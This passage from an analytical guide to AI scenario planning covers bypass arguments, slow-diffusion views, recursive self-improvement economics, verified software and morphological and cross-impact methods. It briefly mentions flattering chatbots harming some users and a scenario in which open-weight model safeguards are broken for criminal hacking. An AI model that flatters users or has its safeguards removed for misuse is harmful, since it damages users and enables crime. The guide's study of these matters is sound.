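The ceiling in these calculations holds only while people keep doing the remaining work in the old way. Drexler thinks they often won't. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he defines his central concept, *implementation capacity*, as the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. AI can help at every stage by proposing designs, speeding up testing, automating production, making new systems easier to use, and monitoring them so that their makers can adapt them. Each stage supplies the next, and people can use what they learn from adapting one system to design another. They can also use greater implementation capacity to build more of it, including better AI.

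*The Bypass Principle* (Drexler, 2025) argues that AI will often bypass bottlenecks instead of removing them. A firm can automate most parts of a job and redesign the rest. It can also replace whole processes. For example, instead of holding months of meetings to agree what a program should do, it could have AI systems question all the future users at once and reconcile their answers. If an organisation refuses to change, a new competitor can replace it, most easily where customers care only about its inputs and outputs, as with a parts supplier. Firms can also get around regulatory bottlenecks by using AI to design products that comply from the start, or by moving work to countries with looser rules.

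He adds that automating 90 per cent of a production system with AI might multiply human effort tenfold, and that worrying about the last 10 per cent would miss the point. As the table above shows, a tenfold gain requires the automated part to take almost no time. If that part runs at ten times its old speed, the gain is 5.3-fold.

The forecast for the court service could reverse if companies write contracts that send disputes to a private arbitration service run largely by AI. The courts may then hold fewer hearings than they do today, even though people have more disputes. That depends on whether the law makes the arbitration service's decisions binding on consumers.

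Drexler argues convincingly that analysts miss bypasses because an existing obstacle is visible, while a route around it usually isn't until somebody builds it. His evidence that AI will find these routes is weaker. He cites protein design, where AI methods overcame a long-standing difficulty, and a Los Alamos study in which researchers worked with an OpenAI model for several days and rated their own productivity gains as "good to excellent". Neither example shows an organisation losing its place to a faster rival.

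### The case for decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate AI methods, applications built on them, and adoption by people and firms, and argue that each moves at its own pace. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of an application. His early adopters are individuals who make simple apps for themselves, and he suggests that a later stage of adaptation might bring extreme personalisation. He warns that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

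Several things limit how quickly a new capability affects the economy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later defence of the essay, lists three: companies have to build products, change how their staff work, and deal with regulation. If a model could argue a small dispute in 2029, it might therefore still take years to develop a product that courts accept, and longer to change the law on who may represent a client.

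Drexler expects slow organisations to lose customers to faster ones, so he doesn't think the slow ones will set the pace. This is probably truer of software suppliers than of courts, hospitals or schools, where a newcomer needs permission to operate and the customer often has no choice of provider. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* suggests reconciling his views with conflicting models by limiting where each one applies, which a planner can do sector by sector.

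Narayanan and Kapoor also object to deriving consequences at all. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that the social effects of powerful technologies emerge from complex interactions with people, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users, surprised most observers, and hardly anyone had written a chain that led to them. The election manipulation that many people predicted has not happened, so their chains failed at some link. Both cases are good reasons to look for evidence for each link. But planning without chains is no safer, because a plan that ignores consequences assumes there are none.

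### Economists' models, and evidence that could decide

Economists have expressed the same disagreement in equations. In *weak-link* models, such as the one Demirer and colleagues use, tasks complement one another, so total output depends heavily on whichever task improves least. Completely automating some of the tasks therefore brings only a finite gain. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) arrange human tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. Wages can keep rising if some tasks always remain beyond the machines and automation is slow enough, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital for the remaining workers to use. Land, minerals and other inputs in fixed supply can limit growth even after full automation.

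In Epoch AI's GATE model, the share of tasks that are automated depends on computing power. Automation raises output, and investors spend part of the extra output on more computing, which automates more tasks. The model also includes the costs of rapid adjustment. Its forecasts depend on how much computing is needed to automate each further task, which nobody has measured for most jobs.

| View | What it assumes | What would support it |
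|---|---|---|
| Bypass | New processes and new firms can avoid the slow human stages | Firms built around AI take customers from older ones; gains in releases catch up with gains in code |
| Slow diffusion | People and institutions set the pace, however good the models are | Test scores keep climbing while use at work and productivity rise slowly, even in new firms |
| Weak links | Some human stage stays necessary, and nothing else can make up for it | Further speed-ups in automated stages add less and less to final output |
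| Race between automation and capital | Machines take over tasks in order of complexity or computing cost | Measured computing costs predict which tasks firms automate next |

Rising benchmark scores fit all four views, but the software data help slightly to distinguish between them. Autocomplete raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, while all three kinds of tool together raised commits by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. More capable tools have so far produced fewer additional releases for each additional commit, as the weak-link view predicts. A bypass would reverse that trend, perhaps among companies founded since the agents appeared, but the study did not compare those companies with older ones.

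### Does AI research feed itself?

The fifth question, about feedback into AI development, deserves separate treatment because strong enough feedback would change every date in a scenario. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI's help with AI research would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if developers add no more chips or researchers. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

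Their test multiplies three numbers, and an acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds one:

(progress in algorithms per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability gained per unit of progress in algorithms) > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. The first is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model's score rises by about 6.5 points when the effective computing behind it grows 2.7-fold. The researchers assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips.

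Nobody has properly measured the second number, which is how much each extra point raises research productivity, so they work out how large it would have to be for the loop to keep going. If better algorithms make training 2.7 times more efficient, the next model scores 6.5 points higher. If each point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, 6.5 points raise research effort 2.7-fold, which brings another 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, and the cycle repeats. Below 15 per cent, each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

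A rough estimate of the actual figure comes from Anthropic's survey of its own engineers, who reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency would return only a 1.75-fold gain in research effort. A loop of that strength still amplifies the effect of new chips and staff, but it fades without them.

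The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4 per cent per point. But one estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, so the 9 per cent estimate passes the test. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that runs coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

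Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the nine authors, call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. The returns also seem to be rising. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people there used early chatbots for snippets of code from 2023, and by 2025–2026 agents were writing and editing some entire files on their own. But code output is a poor measure of research, for the reason Demirer and colleagues found.

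Even a loop that passes the test could stall. Suppose training has two necessary parts and AI improves only one of them. As that part gets cheaper, the other accounts for nearly all the cost and progress stops, just as the untouched two hours limit the ten-hour job. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Experiments also need chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, so thousands of AI researchers might spend their time waiting for results. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

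Cunningham and colleagues think *narrow* capabilities are more likely than *broad* ones to accelerate in the near term. Narrow capabilities help with improving algorithms and similar work that a computer can check, while broad ones matter to the rest of the economy. A planner who includes automated AI research in a scenario should therefore state separately whether it speeds up further research and whether the gains spread beyond checkable work. For the court service, a narrow acceleration might bring excellent case-management software by 2030 but an AI advocate that still misjudges witnesses.

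### One capability across several sectors

Software with machine-checked proofs is a good worked example because the work can be checked and its effects would reach far beyond programming. In *formal verification*, a programmer writes a precise specification of what the code must do and a mathematical proof that the code always does it. A small, simple program then checks the proof. Unlike testing, the proof covers every case, including those nobody thought of.

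There is good evidence that formal verification works. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols that researchers have verified. Yet industry seldom uses it, even for medical devices and aircraft, because few people have the skill and writing proofs by hand costs too much.

Researchers disagree about whether AI will make verified software cheap. Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, Drexler (2024) compares writing verified code to playing Go, because success is unmistakable, a system can try any number of times, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. This makes it well suited to reinforcement learning, and nobody has to trust the model because the checker accepts or rejects each proof. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) counts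 the difficulty of specifying goals as one of two overwhelming obstacles to AI programming. A proof doesn't remove that obstacle, since a program can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing.

Drexler replies that much software needs little new specification. Everyone wants programs that do not crash, hang or let intruders tamper with them. Engineers can replace an old program with a verified one that does the same job, and for new functions AI systems can question users and show them simulated results. The reply is convincing for crashes and break-ins, but weaker for a benefits system whose rules contradict one another. A scenario could therefore assume that by 2031 verified code costs no more than ordinary code does now, at least for programs that are easy to specify.

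Cyber defence would gain first. A correct proof excludes the flaws its specification covers, provided that the hardware works as intended, and this claim is well supported. But attackers can corrupt a memory chip by accessing it in certain patterns, and a factory can build in a weakness. Any estimate of how fast organisations would replace their old systems is a guess. The gap between code and releases suggests that verified replacements could exist for years before most hospitals or water companies install them. AI could also help install them, which is the kind of bypass Drexler has in mind.

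Attackers would respond to verified software, so a scenario in which it ends cybercrime is incomplete. Nearly everything about how they would respond is a guess. An AI system that understands code well enough to prove it correct can presumably also find flaws in code that hasn't been proved correct. Attackers can use that ability at once, while defenders have to rebuild their software and install the new version, so attacks might get worse for several years before they decline. Later, attackers would probably turn to whatever proofs do not cover, such as stolen passwords, deceived staff, faulty specifications and hardware.

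The effect on employment is disputed because it depends on whether demand for software grows as fast as productivity. Suppose a programming team spends half its time writing code, 30 per cent reviewing and testing it, and 20 per cent finding out what users want. AI that only writes code, ten times faster, makes the team 1.8 times as productive. If proofs also make review and testing ten times faster, the team becomes 3.6 times as productive. Its employer then needs fewer people unless demand for software grows at least 3.6-fold. Demand might well grow that much if software becomes cheap and reliable, but use of new apps has been flat, so we shouldn't assume it will. The change in the work itself is easier to foresee. The team would spend most of its time deciding what the software should do.

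The link to treaties is the longest and weakest. States that limit weapons, or the training of large AI models, want to catch cheating without revealing their secrets to inspectors. Drexler proposes monitoring systems with verified software that can search sensitive data freely but report only specific evidence of a violation. Both sides could check the software's proof themselves, so neither would have to trust the other's programmers. The link is a guess, because Drexler presents these systems as a possibility for analysts to explore and no treaty has tested them yet.

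An old argument against it comes from the software engineer David Parnas, who examined the American plan for a computer-controlled shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas (1985) concluded that proofs of correctness could not make the shield's battle-management software reliable, and expected little help from artificial intelligence or automatic programming. A treaty monitor has an easier task than a missile shield, because its designers can write down most of what it must do and test it in peacetime. But no proof about software can remove two difficulties. Each side must be sure that the machine in the other's facility runs the verified program on hardware that has not been tampered with, and a monitor cannot detect anything at a site that a state has not declared.

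The chain also feeds back into AI development. As Drexler points out, every program that passes the checker gives developers a reliable example for training the next model, so a first success should make later ones easier. This mechanism is well supported for work with checkable answers, but whether it also improves the writing of specifications is a guess. Most of the chain depends on that improvement, because better specifications would let verified software spread from kernels and compilers to the programs that hospitals, courts and treaty inspectors use.

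## Combining uncertainties into a set of scenarios

A chain of consequences usually leaves several questions open. The court service may still not know whether technical progress will slow before 2032, whether the law will let AI systems represent clients, or whether the rulings of private AI arbitrators will bind consumers. If each question has two possible answers, there are eight possible futures, and the planners have to choose a few to write up.

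Scenario planners can't study each question separately, because the answer to one can reverse the effect of another. If people can only take disputes to court, AI legal advocates will bring the courts more cases. But if arbitrators' rulings are binding, they may take most small cases to arbitration instead.

Convergence Analysis calls these interactions combination effects and gives an example from AI safety. Taken alone, AGI in about 20 years looks better than AGI in about 5, because people would have longer to prepare. But if making AI safe turns out to be easy, the earlier date might be better.

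### The two-axis grid

Workshops usually limit the number of combinations by considering only two uncertainties. Participants pick the two that seem most uncertain, draw them as crossing axes, and write a scenario for each of the four quarters. In an essay on AI and jobs, the technology publisher O'Reilly crosses the speed of AI's impact with employers' purpose in using it.

| | Employers mostly cut costs | Employers mostly do more |
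|---|---|---|
| Gradual impact | *Slow Squeeze*: slightly fewer entry-level jobs and more pressure on wages each year | *Augmentation Economy*: AI makes individual workers more productive, and the gains spread widely |
| Fast impact | *Displacement Crisis*: mass layoffs | *Great Transformation*: new industries, with a painful transition |

A grid like this is easy to remember, and a manager can sort each week's news into its quarters. However, the essay first treats AI's capability and its adoption as separate axes, then combines them into one for the size of the impact to make room for the grid's second axis. A gradual impact could then mean weak AI that everybody uses or powerful AI that hardly anybody uses. A retraining programme can wait for better models if the AI is weak, but it has to be ready in advance if powerful AI is barely used, because a change in the law or a new competitor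 could release its effects quickly.

Some of the essay's evidence does not fit any quarter. American firms seem to be neither hiring nor firing much, and a study of 25,000 Danish workers found that AI changed their tasks but had no measurable effect on their pay or hours.

The essay suggests repeating the exercise with other pairs of axes. This brings in more uncertainties but still misses most of the effects of combining them. The court service could draw three grids from its three questions and fill in all twelve quarters, but each quarter would leave one question unanswered.

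Adding more positions to each axis helps a little. Convergence Analysis combines the economist Anton Korinek's three timelines (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, AGI in about 5) with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. This produces a grid of nine scenarios, which a careful reader can still compare one by one.

### How fast the combinations multiply

*Morphological analysis* removes the limit of two axes. The planner lists the possible states of every factor, forms all the combinations, and removes those that contradict themselves. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of states, so ten factors with five states each give

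5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

A planner who gave each combination one minute would need about 81 working years to get through them.

The method is workable because most contradictions are between two factors. Ten factors with five states each form 45 pairs of factors, and each of these has 25 possible pairs of states, so the planner has to make 1,125 judgements. Each pair of states judged impossible rules out 390,625 combinations, or one twenty-fifth of the full list.

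Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason directly about four to six factors at most, depending on how many states each has. It reviews several ways of coping with more:

- Planners can ask a narrower question. A plan for one company or one area of law needs fewer factors than a plan for a whole society.
- They can assess each factor separately. Hua and Belfield did this when they asked whether European competition law would still work under different kinds of AI development. Their five factors gave 486 combinations. Working through the factors one by one made the task manageable, but lost most of the combination effects.
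- They can use the dependencies between factors to eliminate combinations by computer.
- They can draw the dependencies as a map. Clarke and colleagues linked 26 factors, each with factors of its own, to the probability of an existential catastrophe. A planner can then represent a policy as a change to one factor and follow its effects. Such a map takes a lot of work to draw, and one wrong link can mislead everyone who uses it.

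*AI Clarity* describes a research programme in which Convergence Analysis planned to collect published scenarios, identify the factors on which they differ, and combine those factors to find scenarios nobody had written. The group gives priority to futures in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years, since society would then have the least time to adapt. Starting from published scenarios saves work, but any factor missing from all of them will also be missing from the new combinations.

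### From 25 parameters to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to build a set of AI scenarios it published in 2025, and described its method in enough detail for readers to repeat part of the analysis.

The team started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. It then looked for parameters in the middle of the causal chain. It dropped chip supply as too far upstream, because chips matter mainly through their effect on automated AI research. It dropped job losses as too far downstream, because they depend largely on how well AI works without supervision. Another of the 25, the result of the November 2024 American presidential election, was settled during the project.

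Nine parameters remained, and the team defined each so that the answer is yes or no.

| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
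| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
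| Escalating rivalry | The American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to win an AI race |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful or risky models |

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four exclusions. The Centre used these exclusions as aids to judgement, but applying them as hard rules would shrink the list of combinations as follows.

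| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less while AI is less capable | 384 |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated research | Governments would probably not race without the gains from automated research | 320 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no safety agreement | Both kinds of lead cannot exist at once without an agreement | 280 |
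| Powerful open-weight models, no effective guardrails | Futures with misuse matter more for policy | 210 |

The exclusions leave five of the eight combinations of answers on automated research, alignment and rivalry, three of the four on open weights and guardrails, and seven of the eight on the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement. They don't affect the question of useful agents, so both of its answers remain. That makes 5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210 combinations in total.

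210 scenarios are too many to write or read, so the team grouped the combinations around the situations it thought policymakers most needed to consider. One was a tense contest between the United States and China, with automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. Under the four rules, 24 of the 210 combinations fit that description. The team wrote a separate scenario for a different answer on, say, open-weight models only if that answer would change the decisions policymakers faced. This produced about ten *archetypes*, each standing for many similar combinations.

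Outside experts then changed the set. The Centre's 20 experts came from academia, civil society and government, and none worked directly for the AI industry. The first draft assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Experts suggested that the two powers might instead settle into a long stand-off, so the team wrote both endings. The team also rewrote an ending after Chinese developers released strong open-weight models. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the published set, has five main scenarios with two endings each: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

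The published rules therefore cut the list from 512 to 210, and grouping reduced it to about ten. Most of the selection happened in the grouping, which depended on the team's judgement and which an outsider cannot repeat.

### Weak points in the exclusions

The rule about the front-runner follows logically only if the front-runner is American, since an American company a year ahead of everybody must be at least a year ahead of China. The Centre for Future Generations did not say that the front-runner must be American. If a Chinese developer is a year ahead, the leading American one is behind, so the American lead over China is less than a year and both answers are "yes". A front-runner in a third country would break the rule too. The Centre's explanation also describes a narrow American lead as one of *at least* a year, which is the opposite of its own definition. On that wording, any American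 front-runner would meet both conditions, and the rule would exclude an ordinary future.

A planner could avoid the problem by using a single factor for who leads, with four possible states. In the first three, an American developer leads, and nobody is within a year of it, only other American developers are, or at least one foreign developer is. In the fourth, a developer from China or another foreign country leads. These states can't overlap, so the planner doesn't need to exclude any combinations of them.

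The open-weight rule does not match its explanation. The Centre writes that, to concentrate on harmful cases, it left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. But the rule as coded deletes open-weight models combined with failed guardrails, which are the harmful cases. Reversing the rule would still leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them would be different. Even the reversed rule would not quite express what the team meant, because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools and does not mention open-weight models.

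The published scenarios suggest that the team followed its explanation rather than its code. In the ending *Decentralised mayhem*, a research group breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model in December 2027, and criminals use the unrestricted copies for automated hacking.

The other two rules do not describe contradictions either. A world with no automated AI research and no scalable alignment is possible, since it was the actual world when the Centre published its work. The team argues that alignment makes little difference in such a world, which is a good reason to let one scenario cover both answers on alignment. But a reader who treats the combination as impossible will rule out the world as it was then. The rule on rivalry is a judgement about plausibility. Governments might start a race in 2027, for example, because they *expect* automated research, even if the breakthrough only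 comes in 2029. A yes-or-no list without dates cannot represent that order of events.

These choices raise the share of combinations that include automated AI research from half of the original 512 to 80 per cent of the remaining 210 (168). The share rises because two rules removed only futures without automated research, so it is not evidence that such research is likely.

A set of scenarios can also omit a possibility that its parameters don't cover. The Centre's estimates of growth in the year's largest training run range from 2.5-fold a year in Plateau to 3.5-fold in Take-off, with growth slowing over time in every scenario. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute since 2020 at fivefold a year. The two measures differ slightly, since the Centre counts only the largest run, but none of the five scenarios seems to show what happens if the recent trend continues. A planner can catch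 this kind of omission by checking that the range for each technology driver includes its latest measured value.

The Centre still presents its five finished scenarios on a two-axis grid, according to whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Advanced AI* that these axes are "not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate. The grid is harmless as a guide for readers because the narratives cover the other parameters, but building a new set of scenarios from its two axes could leave those parameters out.

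### Expert judgement and survey scores

*AI Scenarios 2030* (British Government Office for Science, 2026) and *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, US National Intelligence University, 2022) reduce the number of combinations in other ways.

| | Factors | Possible combinations | How they chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | 9, yes or no | 512 | Exclusions, then grouping by the team | 5 scenarios with 2 endings each |
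| Government Office for Science | 6, scored from 1 to 5 | 15,625 | Research and expert judgement, building on an earlier set | 5 scenarios |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14, with 3 or 4 states each | 15,116,544 | Survey scores and a clustering program | 4 scenarios |

The British team had first used the method in 2023, with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the implausible combinations, leaving 13. Experts then chose five of these by voting for the most diverse and informative scenarios, so the vote did not rank the scenarios by likelihood.

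For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept broadly the same uncertainties, but reviewers' comments led it to separate labour displacement from adoption (how widely people use AI). The six uncertainties are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation.

The Centre for Future Generations excluded job losses because they follow from other parameters. That is a weak reason for a government to exclude them, since ministries have to plan for unemployment whatever its causes. But including a factor that depends on others produces many combinations that make no sense, such as very high job displacement with very low AI adoption, and someone has to remove them.

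Even the lowest score on each British scale means some change. A score of 1 for capability means AI that is substantially better than in 2026, and a 1 for adoption means widespread use. The team has in effect built its predetermined elements into the scales, so every combination includes them.

Two of the British scenarios show why capability and adoption need separate scales. *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* both score 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, adoption also scores 1 and AI adds little to economic growth. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries offer cheap, capable open-weight models, adoption reaches about 3, and AI displaces far more workers and helps far more criminals.

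None of the office's scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. The office acknowledges that they generally assume better AI leads to wider adoption, although laws, organisations or public distrust could keep adoption low even if capability is high. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this future. A ministry that takes their argument seriously should add a sixth scenario, for example with capability at 4 and adoption at 1 or 2.

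The team also added a new scenario, *Augmented Growth*, to balance the risks in the set with more opportunities. Balance is a reasonable aim for a set that many departments will use, but it doesn't ensure coherence, so an added scenario still has to pass the same test for contradictions.

Kilian and colleagues wanted to derive their scenarios from data. They listed 14 factors, such as the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the type of organisation that develops it, and the strength of international governance. The factors have 46 possible states, according to the paper's table (the text gives 47). The researchers then asked specialists to rate how likely each state was and how much impact it would have on security and stability. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact.

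The researchers then paired the states and averaged each pair's scores. For example, respondents gave AGI a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. A clustering program sorted 1,120 such pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a scenario for each group.

The averaging is the weakest step. If the ratings are probabilities, two states cannot be more likely to occur together than the less likely one is to occur at all. An arms race scored 0.67 and strong international governance scored 0.43, so the chance of both is at most 0.43, and probably much lower because each tends to prevent the other. Averaging gives the pair 0.55, which is higher than the score for AGI with a competitive transition. The survey could not correct this, because the researchers told respondents to rate every state independently and did not ask which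 states belong together.

The clusters therefore group states that have similar ratings but may have no causal connection. In the *Accelerating Change* scenario, for example, safety standards and governance do fairly well even though rival blocs of nations are competing for dominance. Kilian and colleagues describe some of the scenario's conditions as less intuitive, and value the unusual combinations. Similar ratings do not explain why such conditions would occur together, but the combination can be a useful surprise if the writer finds a cause for it.

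The results also reflect what experts believed in 2022. Convergence Analysis points out that scenarios made this way are only as predictive as the forecasts behind them. In three of the four scenarios, advanced AI arrives in 2042 or later. Only the fourth, *Emergence*, covers the dates around 2030 that several forecasters now give.

### Cross-impact balance

Survey scores capture too little of how factors affect one another, and exclusions can only allow or forbid a combination. Most influences fall in between. For example, a race between governments makes a treaty harder to reach, but not impossible. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's *cross-impact balance* method scores how strongly each factor's state favours or hinders the states of the others, and keeps the combinations whose states support one another.

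The table shows how the method works, using a small example with three factors and invented scores. The factors are whether developers have automated AI research, whether the race between governments is intense or mild, and whether there is a treaty limiting AI development. Each row shows how one state affects the others. A positive score means it makes the state at the top of the column more likely, and a negative score means it makes that state less likely.

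| Influence of | on automated research | on an intense race | on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research automated | – | +2 | +1 |
| Research not automated | – | −1 | −1 |
| Intense race | +1 | – | −2 |
| Mild race | 0 | – | +2 |
| Treaty | −2 | −2 | – |
| No treaty | +1 | +1 | – |

The opposite outcomes get the same scores with the sign reversed. An intense race, for instance, adds 1 to automated research and subtracts 1 from research that is not automated. Each number should have a reason that others can challenge. Here, automated research adds 2 to an intense race because each government would fear that the other might pull far ahead, and it adds 1 to a treaty because the same fear might also lead them to negotiate.

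To test a combination, the planner adds up the influences on each factor. A positive sum supports the outcome at the top of the column, a negative sum supports its opposite, and zero supports either. A combination is consistent if every factor is in a state that the other two support.

Suppose developers have automated research, the race is intense and there is no treaty. Automated research gets +1 from the race and +1 from the lack of a treaty, a total of +2, so it holds. The intense race gets +2 from automated research and +1 from the lack of a treaty, a total of +3, so it also holds. A treaty gets +1 from automated research and −2 from the race, a total of −1, so the lack of a treaty holds too.

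| Research | Race | Treaty | Sum for automated research | Sum for an intense race | Sum for a treaty | Supports itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Intense | None | +2 | +3 | −1 | Yes |
| Automated | Intense | Treaty | −1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Automated | Mild | None | +1 | +3 | +3 | No |
| Automated | Mild | Treaty | −2 | 0 | +3 | No |
| Not automated | Intense | None | +2 | 0 | −3 | No |
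| Not automated | Intense | Treaty | −1 | −3 | −3 | No |
| Not automated | Mild | None | +1 | 0 | +1 | No |
| Not automated | Mild | Treaty | −2 | −3 | +1 | Yes |

Only two of the eight combinations are self-sustaining. In one, automated research and an intense race reinforce each other and no treaty stops them. In the other, a treaty holds back both automation and the race, and the mild race helps the treaty survive. A workshop that considered the three factors separately might have written a compromise scenario in which research is automated, the race is mild and a treaty is in force. With these scores, that scenario would not last, because the treaty would push developers to give up automated research.

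The result depends on the scores, so planners should test how easily it changes. Suppose automated research alarmed governments enough to score +3 for a treaty instead of +1. In the race world, the sum for a treaty would rise from −1 to +1, and that world would no longer support itself, leaving only the treaty world. The planners now know which of their guesses matters most and can look for evidence about how governments respond to alarming advances in technology.

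The method also rejects doubtful combinations less firmly than an exclusion does. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an escalating rivalry without automated research. In the example, an intense race with neither automated research nor a treaty also fails, but the table shows that it fails because the race and the lack of a treaty both push developers to automate research. Such a world could exist for years before changing into another.

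Planners shouldn't delete every combination that fails the test. A self-supporting combination tends to last once it exists, so it suits a scenario set in the distant future. But a court service planning for 2032 may spend the whole period in a combination that is still changing, and it will still need judges during that time.

The number of scores also grows quickly, although far more slowly than the number of combinations. The example needed 12 scores, but ten factors with five states each would need 2,250, and a group of experts would struggle to give a separate reason for each one.

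### The order of events

The order in which changes happen can determine which self-supporting combination the world reaches. Suppose the example starts without automated research, with a mild race and no treaty. From there, the scores favour both automated research and a treaty. If governments sign the treaty first, the world reaches the self-supporting combination with a treaty. If developers automate research first and the race intensifies before governments can agree, it reaches the one without.

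Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, point out that morphological analysis and cross-impact balance both produce end states but leave out the events that lead to them. Their program searches through sequences of events. The analyst describes the starting situation, the actors' aims and the possible events, and sets a maximum number of events. The program then returns one scenario for each distinct outcome it can reach within that limit.

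They also hope to make scenario planning quicker. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, two of whom direct scenario programmes at Oxford's business school, warn that the usual methods can take too much time and money when leaders need answers fast. The Centre for Future Generations took eight months to get from its first combinations to its final text. A computer program can run again whenever the starting situation changes.

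In one test, Abdelwahed and colleagues gave the program the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair could be at war or not, so there were 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. With at most five events, the program found eight scenarios, which between them put five pairs of countries at war. By the start of 2026, three wars had broken out among the six countries, all between pairs the program had found. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the researchers published the work after the wars and could have been influenced by them when choosing the countries and possible events. In another test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found both the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships away from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

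Their simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis shows why a planner has to check the whole sequence of events. A united group of oil producers can impose an embargo, and a united group can later split. Each event is possible when it happens, but if the group splits during the embargo, the story has a divided group enforcing it. The program therefore needs a rule that the producers must be united at every moment of an embargo.

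## Writing one detailed path through time

Before planners can test a policy against a combination such as "automated research, an intense race, no treaty", someone has to write down how the world gets there, with dates, actors and reasons. The best-known AI scenarios were mostly written forward from the present, without an ending chosen in advance, whereas novelists often choose an ending and arrange the events to reach it.

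### One year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo used this forward method for *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026. Several events seemed implausible, but he kept them because he could think of nothing more plausible.

Once a period is written, the writer treats its events as fact when working out the next one. Suppose a writer gives a licensing law for AI models a 40 per cent chance of passing in 2027 and decides to include it. In the chapter on 2028, the writer ignores that probability and asks what developers, customers and foreign governments would do once the law is in force.

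In practice, the method has five steps:

1. Describe the present: the best systems, what they cost, and what each important actor wants.
2. Extend the technology drivers by one period, such as a quarter or a year.
3. Ask what each actor now knows, what it would like to do, and what prevents it.
4. Write down the result as fact, with dates and quantities.
5. Compare it with the earlier periods. If an event needs something that has not happened, add the missing cause to an earlier period or drop the event, then rewrite everything that follows.

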